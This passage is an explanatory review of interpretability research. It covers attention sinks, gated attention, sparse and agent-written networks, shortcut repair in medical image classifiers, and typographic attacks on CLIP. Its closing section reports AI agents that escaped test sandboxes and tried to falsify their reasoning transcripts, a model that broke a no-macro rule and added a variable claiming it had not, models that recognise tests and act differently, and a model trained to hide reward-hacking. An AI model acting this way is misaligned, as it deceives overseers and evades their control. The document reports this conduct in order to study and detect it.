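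Keeping four tokens was therefore enough to repair existing models. They could then process up to 4 million tokens, and did so up to 22.2 times faster than with the best working alternative. They still could not use any text that the program had dropped.

The researchers also tried two changes to the design, training small models with 160 million parameters from scratch. One put a learned sink token at the start of every training text. The other added 1 to the denominator of the formula, so that the weights no longer had to add up to 1. With three scores of −5, for example, the weights would total only 0.02. The table gives perplexity when the program kept different numbers of initial tokens, with the learned sink counted as one of them:

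| Design | None kept | One kept | Four kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27.87 | 18.49 | 18.05 |
| Extra 1 in the denominator | 29,214 | 19.90 | 18.01 |
| Learned sink token | 1,235 | 18.01 | 18.02 |

The model with a learned sink needed only that one token, whereas the model with the altered denominator still relied on ordinary initial tokens. The learned-sink model still needed an attention sink, however, and failed badly without the learned one. Like a register, the learned sink moved surplus attention where it would do no harm.

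Designers can also build a sink into the attention calculation. Each token has a key, which determines how much attention it receives, and a value, which is what it contributes. *DINOv3* tested giving every attention layer an extra learned key and value that belong to no patch, an idea from research on outliers in language models. The addition reduced the long patch vectors but did not eliminate them, and the scores were slightly lower than with registers, at 86.5 per cent on ImageNet and 52.7 on ADE20K.

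### Gated attention

A gate offers another way out. It multiplies a head's output by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the current token, so the head can contribute nothing wherever its attention goes:

gated output = output × σ(Wx)

Here x is the current token's vector, W is a set of learned weights, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared more than 30 variants of this idea, mainly on a language model with 15 billion parameters. These are some of their results:

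| Gate | Attention on the first token (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 6.026 |
| Separate for each head, applied to its output | 4.8 | 5.761 |
| The same, but shared by all heads | 30.1 | 5.801 |
| Applied to the values before the head combines them | 29.7 | 5.820 |
| Separate for each head, but never below 0.5 | 45.1 | 5.900 |

The best gate almost eliminated the sink and gave the lowest perplexity, but removing the sink explains only part of the improvement. The shared gate achieved 85 per cent of the reduction in perplexity while leaving 30 per cent of attention on the first token. Qiu and colleagues think gates also help by adding a non-linear step between two linear steps that would otherwise act as a single, less flexible one. Extra parameters do not explain the result, because a gate with one number per head added only 1.6 million parameters and lowered perplexity to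 5.792, whereas adding 201 million parameters as extra heads lowered it only to 5.953.

The gates increased running time by less than 2 per cent and made training more stable. The gated model also did better when the researchers extended the models to texts longer than those they had trained on. Before the extension, the gated and ungated models scored almost equally at 32,000 tokens on a test of long texts. After it, the gated model scored 58.8 at 128,000 tokens and the ungated one 31.7. Qiu and colleagues suspect that sinks adapt poorly to the extension but have no rigorous explanation.

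Gated attention was mainly introduced to improve performance and turned out to remove a known oddity, although Yelysei Bondarenko and colleagues had used gates in 2023 specifically to remove extreme activations, which make a model hard to compress. Attention maps should be easier to read when half the attention no longer goes to one token, but Qiu and colleagues did not test this.

### Recall tests from induction heads

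An induction head continues a repeated pattern. If "Harry Potter" appears early in a text, the head raises the logit for "Potter" after the next "Harry". Elhage and colleagues found that two heads in different layers produce this behavior in small transformers. The earlier head adds to each token a record of the token before it, so the record at "Potter" is "Harry". At the second "Harry", the induction head attends to the token with that record and copies it to the output.

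This gave designers something specific to test in alternatives to attention. Attention compares every token with all the earlier ones, so the computation it requires grows with the square of the text's length. A state space model instead updates a fixed-size summary with each token, which takes much less computation for long texts. But the summary may not keep a particular token that the model needs later.

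*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022) used two tests to look for this weakness. In the induction test, a special marker appears in a string of letters and again at the end, and the model must name the letter that followed the marker the first time. In associative recall, which came from earlier work, the model sees pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3" and must answer "2" when "a" appears again. The table gives the accuracy of two-layer models:

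| Model | Induction (%) | Associative recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| S4D, a state space model | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The paper attributes the older models' failures to their inability to remember what came after a particular event or compare tokens across the sequence. Its own design, H3, adds both abilities by combining a state space model that remembers recent tokens with one that stores information for longer, and by using multiplication to compare tokens. The discovery of induction heads thus set the design's goal but did not provide its components. The test strings were short and artificial, so a perfect score on them does not show that a model will handle ordinary text as well as attention does.

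Designers still use recall tests. *HiPPO Zoo* (2026) describes a state space model with an explicit memory, in which researchers can see where the model writes each pair and later reads it. The model scored 100 per cent on associative recall, while S4D and a transformer with a similar number of parameters stayed near the 33 per cent expected from guessing. Attention had solved a version of this task perfectly in the H3 tests, so the transformer's failure probably reflects its size or training, and the readable memory is the more interesting result.

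### Transformers with mostly zero weights

Sparse autoencoders try to separate the concepts mixed together in a trained network, but a network can also be trained to mix them less in the first place. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), from OpenAI, describes language models in which training forces most of the weights to zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it harder for the network to spread one concept across many neurons.

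To test whether this helped, the researchers removed as much as they could from a sparse and a dense model while preserving each model's performance on a set of simple tasks. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller in the sparse model. The two models had similar prediction errors on general text, so worse performance doesn't explain the sparse model's smaller circuits. When the researchers deleted only the circuits, performance fell sharply, which shows that the model had no equally good alternative way to do the tasks.

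*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights. One weight can play different roles in different circuits, so an explanation that holds for one task may fail on another. The study found that a substantial share of the non-zero weights in sparse models had an explanation of their own, far more than in dense models, including the small pretrained model Pythia-70m. The zero weights need no explanation, so together with the explained weights they make up a large part of the network.

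Computer chips gain little from zeros scattered through a table of weights, so a sparse model that performs as well as a dense one takes much more computation to train and run. Sparse models are therefore more useful for research than as replacements for current systems. OpenAI's paper describes an attempt to connect them to existing dense models with "bridges", linear maps that translate between the two models' activations. Training makes the models work even when some layers come from one and some from the other. This could let researchers study a dense model through its sparse partner, but two layers can be interchangeable and still compute their results differently.

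### Networks written by a language model

Cammarata and colleagues wrote the weights of a curve detector by hand to test their account of InceptionV1. Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, gave this kind of work to AI agents. An agent writes code that sets every weight in a small transformer, tests the network, and revises the code over 30 to 50 rounds. The agent may not use any training, and a separate agent checks for violations and for changes that a person could not understand.

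Claude Opus 5.5's networks reached 100 per cent accuracy on new examples in all 13 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and multiplication. The smallest networks to do so had a median of 166 parameters. The weaker models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, were about as accurate but needed far larger networks, with medians of 41,600 and 100,000 parameters respectively.

The network for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers shows how readable the results can be. It repeatedly replaces A and B with their difference and the smaller of the two:

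(A, B) → (|A − B|, min(A, B))

This never changes the greatest common divisor. Starting from 12 and 18, the pairs are (6, 12), (6, 6), (0, 6) and (6, 0), and the answer is 6. Each step needs only three ReLU units, for example

u₁ = ReLU(A − B), u₂ = ReLU(B − A), u₃ = ReLU(A)

because |A − B| = u₁ + u₂ and min(A, B) = u₃ − u₁. The network repeats the step 1,000 times, which is exactly what 999 and 1 require. Anyone who understands this can also predict a failure that the test did not cover. The tests used numbers of up to three digits, and the same network would run out of steps on 2,001 and 1.

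Language tasks were harder. On three of four tasks, the agent's networks scored well above a baseline that always gives the most common answer, but they failed to recognise paraphrases. The best network for judging whether a review is positive contains 1,515 handwritten word patterns and a crude rule for words like "not".

To test whether the networks were understandable, Mehta and colleagues had Opus 5.5 describe each one in at most 200 words, then had a fresh session rebuild it from the description. The rebuilt networks were still perfect on the algorithmic tasks and lost an average of 1.4 percentage points on the language tasks. Accuracy alone is weak evidence, since the model can already sort without a description. The networks' size is stronger evidence, because the rebuilt algorithmic networks had only 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals, compared with 2,043 times for networks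 built without a description. But the same language model wrote and interpreted the descriptions, so the test does not show that people would understand them equally well.

The method also produced networks that predict brain activity. The agent writes the features, and an ordinary regression then fits them to the recordings. For people listening to stories, the correlation between predicted and actual activity jumped from 0.067 to 0.104. The researchers read the new features and found that they encoded only how far through the story a word came. Brain signals in this dataset start high and end low in every scan, regardless of the story. A network with opaque features could have exploited this flaw in the data without anyone noticing.

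For people looking at photographs, the agent wrote an 865-line program with 14 kinds of computation, including edge filters and measures of how contours curve. The table gives its correlation with brain activity in a dataset that played no part in the search:

| Model | Early visual areas | Later areas, including those for faces and places |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier interpretable model | 0.400 | 0.256 |
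| Written by the agent | 0.443 | 0.317 |
| AlexNet, trained in the usual way | about the same as the agent's | 0.391 |

The paper's experiments cost about $17,500 in total, which is modest for research but a lot for networks this small. The gap in the later visual areas is a bigger obstacle. The agent mostly combined known operations in one or two stages, and nobody has yet found a way to write the many layers of increasingly abstract features that an ordinary vision model learns in training.

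## Finding and repairing faults in image models

Researchers also use interpretability to find and repair faults in existing networks. A common fault is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training photographs but is unrelated to what the network should recognise. Skin-cancer classifiers are a standard example. Doctors often photograph moles next to rulers, plasters or ink marks. If these appear more often with one diagnosis than another, a network can learn to use them to predict the diagnosis.

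Ordinary tests rarely expose a shortcut, because the test photographs usually come from the same collection as the training ones. For example, *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* notes that the test images in ISIC 2019, a public collection of skin photographs, include no melanomas with a plaster. A network that classified any mole with a plaster as harmless would be right on every test image with a plaster, but would miss a melanoma that had a plaster beside it. Melanoma classifiers are already reaching dermatology offices and self-screening apps, according to *More than skin deep* (2024), an article from the University of Washington's Allen School.

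*Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) shows how severe shortcut learning can be. The researchers added noise that matched the label to every training image. An ordinary network trained on these images scored 1.000 on test images where the noise agreed with the label and 0.000 where it contradicted the label. A network trained without the noise scored 0.858 on the contradictory images.

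Repairing a shortcut takes four steps:

1. Find the feature inside the network.
2. Show that it affects predictions, for example by adding a plaster to photographs that have none.
3. Remove the feature, or retrain the network so that it stops relying on it.
4. Test the network again on images in which the cue points to the wrong answer.

*Reveal to Revise* (2023) presents finding and repairing faults as a cycle, because a network may have several shortcuts. The researchers found that skin classifiers used plasters, rulers and skin markers in the images, and that networks estimating children's bone age used the letter "L" on hand X-rays. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) extended the method to four medical datasets and to a vision transformer.

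### Searching a network by meaning

The first step is slow if someone has to look through every neuron. SemanticLens, which Maximilian Dreyer and colleagues introduced in 2025, makes the neurons searchable with words. It works as follows:

1. For each neuron, collect the images that activate it most, usually 30, and crop each to the part that mattered.
2. Run the crops through CLIP or a similar model and average the results. This gives one vector ϑ per neuron.
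3. Compute how much each neuron contributes to each prediction, using the method that earlier identified the dotted texture on the Northern Flicker.

To search for "watermark", the researcher uses the same model to convert the word into a vector q and looks for neurons with a high score:

score = cos(q, ϑ) − cos(q₀, ϑ)

Here q₀ is the vector for an empty description, and subtracting its similarity removes matches that have nothing to do with the word.

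An audit compares each neuron with two lists of descriptions, one of valid evidence and one of known shortcuts, and records its highest score on each list. The score is the neuron's similarity to a description minus its similarity to an empty description. Suppose the neuron's best matches are "ruler" on the shortcut list, with a similarity of 0.30, and "irregular border" on the valid list, with 0.21. If its similarity to the empty description is 0.20, it scores 0.10 for shortcuts and 0.01 for valid evidence, so it probably detects rulers. The researcher then checks whether it contributes much to any diagnosis. A person also has to inspect the neurons that match neither list.

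Dreyer and colleagues tried this on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They found neurons for palm trees, watermarks and Indian people among those that contributed to "ox" but matched no description. These features all appear in the training photographs of oxen. They also audited 26 other classes and found that the network relied partly on background or misleading features for every one. For example, it used snow to recognise shovels and a neuron for people with dark skin to recognise steel drums.

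They then applied SemanticLens to a VGG-16 network that separates melanomas from other skin conditions. The valid list came mainly from the ABCDE rule that dermatologists use to spot melanomas: asymmetry, an irregular border, varied colour, a large diameter and evolution over time. For step 2 they used a version of CLIP trained on skin images. The network had neurons for several recognised signs, including irregular streaks and a "blue-white veil" for melanoma and a regular border for harmless moles. It also had neurons for rulers, blue plasters and reddened skin. Plasters and reddened skin counted strongly towards "not melanoma", while rulers counted slightly more towards melanoma.

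The researchers had put these cues on the shortcut list because earlier studies had reported them, so the skin audit located cues that were already suspected rather than discovering new ones. SemanticLens also has the weakness of labelling neurons by the images that activate them most.

### Pruning compared with retraining

Dreyer and colleagues compared two repairs of the skin classifier. In the first, they removed 40 of the 512 neurons in a late layer, without retraining. In the second, they deleted the training photographs that contained the shortcuts and retrained the network, randomly pasting artificial rulers and plasters onto images so that these objects no longer predicted the diagnosis.

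Pruning and retraining both raised accuracy on test photographs without the cues, and reported accuracy on melanomas rose from 71.4 to 72.8 per cent. The difference between the repairs appeared when the researchers added plasters, rulers and a red tint to clean test photographs. Retraining greatly reduced the effect of all three, but pruning reduced it only slightly. After pruning, the tint still lowered accuracy on non-melanomas by more than 20 per cent.

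All the image information the network uses passes through that late layer, so the 472 remaining neurons must have carried enough information about the cues to change the answer. Some of them may have responded to plasters too weakly for plasters to appear among their top images.

The comparison somewhat favours retraining, because the retrained network was trained on pasted cues much like those in the test. The red tint result is also puzzling. If the network uses red skin as evidence against melanoma, the tint should have made it better at recognising non-melanomas. But the tint covered the mole as well as the surrounding skin, so it may have activated colour features that the network uses to detect melanoma. If so, the test measured a different fault from the one the audit had found.

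The internal search still contributed to the better repair, since the researchers used the neurons' top images to identify which training photographs to remove. Retraining also has to suit the fault. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning*, altering the training images raised the score on contradictory images from 0.223 to 0.800 when the cue was one kind of inserted square, but left it at 0.000 when the cue was noise. Retraining may also be impossible for people with limited access to the training data, and *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) points out that repairs without retraining are particularly useful to them.

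### Switching off the heads that read text

Pruning might work better when a few components carry most of the information about a cue. Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dyslexify*, using typographic attacks against CLIP. They first trained probes on the class token at every layer of five OpenCLIP models. Information about the object built up gradually, but information about the written word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network. Attention layers added this word information and MLP blocks tended to reduce it, so the researchers concentrated on attention heads.

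To find the heads responsible, they added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured where each head looked when it updated the class token:

T = Σ (attention to patches with text / attention to all patches)

The sum runs over the photographs. If a head gives 0.3 of its attention to text, 0.1 to other patches and 0.6 to the class token, it scores 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 for that image. A few heads, all in the second half of the network, scored far above the rest.

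A high score shows only where a head looks, so Dyslexify also tests what happens without it:

1. Rank all the heads by T.
2. Take the next head and set its contribution to the class token to zero.
3. If this does not improve accuracy on attacked images, restore the head and move on. Stop after ten such heads in a row.
4. If it helps but ordinary accuracy is now at least one percentage point below the original model's, restore the head and stop. Otherwise, leave it off and return to step 2.

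The final circuits contained 8 to 29 heads, at most about 10 per cent of the total. Switching these heads off raised accuracy by 9 to 31 percentage points on three sets of photographs with misleading words on sticky notes. Accuracy on ordinary images mostly changed by less than one point, although one model lost 1.7 points on identifying types of aircraft.

The researchers also varied how much these heads attended to the patches. The more they forced the heads to attend to the class token instead, the weaker the attacks became. Without intervention, the highest-scoring head in the smallest model attended more to the patches when an image contained text, including watermarks in ordinary photographs.

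Hufe and colleagues then tested Dyslexify on a version of CLIP for skin lesions. On one melanoma dataset, adding misleading text to the images cut the model's accuracy from 84.1 to 62.1 per cent, and Dyslexify restored it to 81.4 per cent. On another dataset, with seven diagnoses, the added text cut accuracy from 35.7 to 19.5 per cent, and Dyslexify recovered only about 5 percentage points.

### Where Dyslexify fails

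The repaired models are much worse at reading text. On one word-recognition test, the smallest model's accuracy fell from 55.5 to 25.0 per cent. That loss may be acceptable in a skin classifier, but not in a model that has to read road signs.

Dyslexify also protects only the class token. Many chatbots that accept images use the patch vectors, which still carry the text. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) switched off text-reading heads for every patch in seven current models that answer questions about images. Accuracy on questions with misleading text rose by 0.01 to 1.73 points, much less than the gains in CLIP.

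Hufe and colleagues did not test attacks designed to get around the defence, because attackers cannot optimise written text using gradients as they can with pixels. An attacker could still try many words, fonts and positions and keep whichever worked.

The most awkward result for Dyslexify is that a simpler defence did better. At a reviewer's suggestion, the researchers used a text-detection program to find words in each image and blurred them before CLIP processed it. The table averages their results over the five models:

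| Defence | Accuracy with added text (%) | Ordinary accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 81.2 |
| Dyslexify | 72.4 | 81.0 |
| Blurring detected text | 76.8 | 81.2 |

Blurring outperformed Dyslexify on all five models. It has to run on every image, whereas Dyslexify adds no work once someone has found the heads. The test used clear printed fonts, which are easy to detect, and the researchers did not report results for blurring handwritten notes. Even so, blurring is probably the better first choice for anyone who only wants to stop these attacks. Vi-CD's steering, another internal defence, was not compared with blurring.

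### Better ways to choose the heads

Defense-Prefix, from 2023, is a trained alternative that leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and learns an extra token to put before each class name in the caption. Hufe and colleagues compared it with Dyslexify on one OpenCLIP model. Dyslexify scored higher on two collections of sticky-note attacks (71.0 against 62.2 per cent, and 76.4 against 71.8), but Defense-Prefix scored higher on a third, Disentangling (82.8 against 60.6).

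A head can look at text without passing on what it says, which may be one reason why Dyslexify sometimes chooses badly. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, therefore examined what each head writes. They trained a sparse transcoder with separate features for each head and applied SemanticLens's measure of how similar a feature's top images are. Features for objects had similar top images, whereas features for text had images with little in common except writing. Heads with unusually low scores were the ones to suppress. The researchers also tried suppressing a head only when its output was much larger than on images without text. The table gives average accuracy over five models:

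| Method | Ordinary images (%) | RTA-100 attacks (%) | Disentangling attacks (%) | PAINT attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 |
| Heads chosen by their features | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 |
| The same heads, only when unusually active | 81.4 | 67.7 | 76.8 | 68.4 |

Choosing heads by their features gave the largest gain on Disentangling, though that collection has only 180 images and PAINT has only 110. Suppressing the heads selectively reduced the protection somewhat but almost eliminated the drop in performance on ordinary images. The comparison does not include blurring.

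The trained features may not have been necessary. In their July paper, Liu and colleagues used random directions in each head's output and measured how strongly patches with text contributed to them. Choosing heads this way gave a score of 71.7 per cent on RTA-100, slightly higher than choosing them by trained features, and took less than a minute per model. This fits the earlier evidence that random directions can match learned ones on practical tasks.

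### Faults that ordinary testing missed

The clearest example is probably the typographic attack, which Gabriel Goh and colleagues described in 2021 after finding individual neurons in CLIP that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. CLIP's high scores on standard photographs had not revealed the problem.

The "ox" neurons are a smaller example. ImageNet accuracy had not revealed the network's reliance on palm trees, and the cue was not on the researchers' list. To test whether it mattered, Dreyer and colleagues generated pictures of palm trees, carts or Indian people without any oxen. With one cue at a time, the network's "ox" score separated these pictures almost perfectly from real photographs of oxen, at above 0.98 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. With all three cues together, the figure fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's five most likely answers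 for more than half the pictures. The internal search found a real fault, but only the output test showed that the cues had to be combined to affect the network's answers much.

Once researchers suspect that a model relies on a misleading cue, they can often confirm it by testing the model's outputs, without looking inside the network. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a tool that edits a real chest X-ray from a written instruction, so researchers can change one finding and see how a diagnostic model responds. Its tests suggested that leading models for diagnosing several conditions may use shortcuts, such as treating one condition as evidence of another. The edited images can also help correct the models. But someone has to decide what to edit, just as Gandelsman and colleagues had to know that location was misleading CLIP before they could remove the heads responsible.

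## Auditing and monitoring language models from the inside

Researchers can often confirm a fault in an image model from the outside, by editing a picture and checking whether the answer changes. This works less well for a language model that can recognise a test and behave differently during it. The model's written reasoning may also omit or misstate what led to its answer. Researchers therefore look for evidence in the model's activations. They translate activations into text to investigate particular cases, and run detectors that need little compute alongside the model to monitor it in use.

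### What written reasoning can miss

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their closed-off computing environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Henry's *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026), two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating, working from a message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning. The agents had looked for ways to falsify those transcripts. METR found small successful alterations in roughly 7 per cent of those it evaluated and could not rule out better ones. Nobody at METR could query the main model, and Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's report or in OpenAI's.

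Henry concludes that the people who most needed to see inside the model could not. But the incident is at least as good an argument for ordinary monitoring as for interpretability. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring written reasoning, which was not running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

Monitoring models' written reasoning may also become less effective. Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK's AI Security Institute warns in *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

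### Turning activations into text

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) works like a sparse autoencoder, except that it uses a passage of English in place of a list of feature strengths. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method in May 2026. It uses two altered copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. Training repeats four steps:

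1. Run ordinary text through the unchanged model, take an activation h from one layer and rescale it to length 1.
2. Insert h into the verbalizer's prompt in place of a word, and have the verbalizer write a description z of up to about 500 tokens.
3. Give the reconstructor only z, and have it produce an estimate ĥ.
4. Compute the error ‖h − ĥ‖² and use it to improve both copies.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary training. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, because the reconstruction error can't be differentiated through a choice of words. If one description of an activation leads to an error of 0.2 and another to an error of 0.5, training makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions like the first.

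Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation, and always guessing it would score 0. Perfect reconstruction would score 1. The trained NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the text leaves out 20 to 40 per cent of the variance.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The two copies could develop a private code, and in some early runs the descriptions became garbled while the score rose. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which reads a passage and describes what a language model would need to keep track of at that point. After this stage, the score is 0.3 to 0.4. Training then penalizes the verbalizer for drifting too far from this starting point.

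To check whether the descriptions contained a hidden code, the researchers paraphrased them, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so the reconstructor apparently relied on the ordinary meaning of the words. The summaries could still bias what the verbalizer writes, since they contain one model's guesses about another's internal processing.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

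Anthropic used NLAs while checking Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. The NLA descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions named the language the model would later use long before it appeared, and hardly mentioned others.

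This suggested that the model had learned in training to guess a user's native language from weak clues. The researchers searched the training data and found prompts translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language. This evidence strongly supports the explanation and is independent of the NLA.

In a second case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. They mentioned deception only at the reported answer, which the researchers read as the model registering the mismatch, not planning to deceive. An attribution graph supported the first part of this account, showing that a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before the tool ran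 and outweighed a feature for the tool's 92.

NLAs also revealed possible cheating by a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. On a training task that prohibited macros, the model used one and added a variable stating that it had not. Its written output did not discuss this, but the NLA descriptions referred to misleading a grader.

To test whether descriptions like these reflect something that affects behaviour, the researchers edited them. They told Opus 4.6 in a system prompt that even numbers earned a reward, then asked it for an odd number, and it almost always gave an even one. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one activation, ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. The model gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than when steered with a random direction. The edit did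 not mention odd numbers, so the effect cannot have come simply from promoting the words in the edit. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service. A similar edit that changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" worked only about half the time.

### Signs that a model recognises a test

Safety tests rely on the model behaving as it would in real use. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and did not question the scenario in its written reasoning. But the NLA's description of one activation included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

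To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the transcript as showing awareness of a test if any of the tokens' descriptions referred to one. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), 16 per cent of transcripts met this criterion on a test of destructive actions while coding, where the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The share was 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, and under 1 per cent in ordinary conversations with users who had allowed Anthropic to train on their data.

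Nobody can check these figures against what the model actually represented, so the researchers tested whether the figures changed as expected. Steering the model towards a direction for being tested raised them in all six evaluations tried, and steering it away lowered them. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered the figure or left it unchanged in all 11 evaluations, though some differences were within the noise.

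These checks support comparisons between tests but not the percentages themselves. With 50 descriptions per transcript, an error in one description per thousand would wrongly flag about 5 per cent of transcripts. The method flagged two of 50 internal coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. It can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test it found less awareness than the model openly stated, because few of the sampled tokens fell near the statement, and even descriptions of neighbouring tokens did not mention it. A model that recognises the format of SWE-bench may also just know the benchmark, without behaving differently because of it.

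An earlier case shows that a model's awareness of being evaluated can change the result of a test. Nanda and colleagues recount that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for being evaluated from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour appeared in roughly 8 per cent of cases. They derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not provide a better one. Steering can have side effects, so the intervention itself might have caused some of the misaligned behaviour, but the original score of zero was clearly not good evidence that the model was safe.

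### Finding a planted motive

Auditors of a production model have no known answer to check their findings against, so Anthropic tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. They had first trained it on invented documents about a University of Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal this. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because reward models supposedly gave such recipes higher scores.

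An AI agent then investigated the model. To win, it had to discover that the model was exploiting known faults in reward models, and finding the chocolate was not enough. Without access to the training data, agents won 12 to 15 per cent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 per cent of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, read the descriptions of the response and found the chocolate labelled as a reward-model bias.

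This is an improvement, but the agents still failed in at least 85 per cent of attempts. NLAs did not help them find significantly more of the odd behaviours. When the agents could search the text that contained the invented study, an ordinary search worked well and NLAs added nothing.

The result also depended on the layer. NLAs trained just before the middle of the model identified the motive, while those trained two thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not what linked them. Earlier work had located the relevant feature near the middle. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to use and might have to train several NLAs.

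### Invented details and high costs

NLA descriptions often contain false statements. One mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Another, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. The general subject was usually right, and statements that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. On average, removing a true statement from a description harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but this is a weak test of any single statement. More training did not reduce the rate of false statements.

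Anyone can check an invented quotation against the original text, but a false statement about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch because the activation is the only record of that reasoning. The verbalizer is itself a capable language model, so it could infer a plausible motive from a few clues in the activation, and the researchers cannot trace which part of the activation led to which sentence. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, argues for this reason that NLAs neither explain a model nor monitor it dependably. This is a fair objection to using a description alone as proof of what a model intended. It seems too harsh for investigations, where the language-switching case shows that an NLA's suggestion can be valuable if someone then checks it by other means.

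An NLA might also miss a planted trigger for bad behaviour, because the model may be unable to describe the trigger even when other methods can detect it.

Compute requirements also limit the method. Training an NLA for Gemma-3-27B, a fairly small open model, took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. The NLA then uses about 500 tokens to describe each activation, so describing one for every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider much longer transcripts impractical, and agents routinely produce them.

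### Monitors that run alongside the model

A monitor runs all the time, so it has to use much less compute than an audit. The simplest kind is a linear probe that estimates the probability of misconduct at each token. The monitor can average these probabilities over a response or take the highest, and it raises an alarm if the result exceeds a chosen threshold. If an activation has 5,000 numbers, the probe needs about 5,000 multiplications per token, a negligible addition to the billions the model already performs. A monitor that reads the text instead needs a second language model to process all of it.

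Using little compute matters because there are so many transcripts to check. For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached real systems during tests. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts (1.9 per cent), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents already known and no others as serious. It used text, but an activation probe could serve as the first stage when misconduct leaves no such obvious traces.

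False alarms are the main difficulty at this scale. Suppose 100 of a million transcripts contain misconduct, and a probe catches 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest:

| Stage | Real cases flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 90 | 9,999 |
| After a second check that dismisses 99% of false alarms | 90 | about 100 |

Fewer than one in a hundred of the probe's alarms would be real, even though the probe sounds accurate. Even with a second check that never dismissed a real case, about half the remaining alarms would be false. A monitor's detection rate is therefore of little use without its false-alarm rate and an estimate of how rare the misconduct is.

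Probes are also limited by their training examples. Nanda and colleagues describe a lie detector that responds only to explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a test made of such cases but fail on a model that deceives more subtly. Training a model until the probe stops flagging it might also teach the model to avoid the direction the probe reads while continuing to misbehave.

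According to Lindsey's December 2026 update, Anthropic now runs production monitors built on tools that translate activations into text. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An imperfect internal monitor can still be useful as an extra layer if it catches some cases that a text monitor misses.

### Why two laboratories changed course

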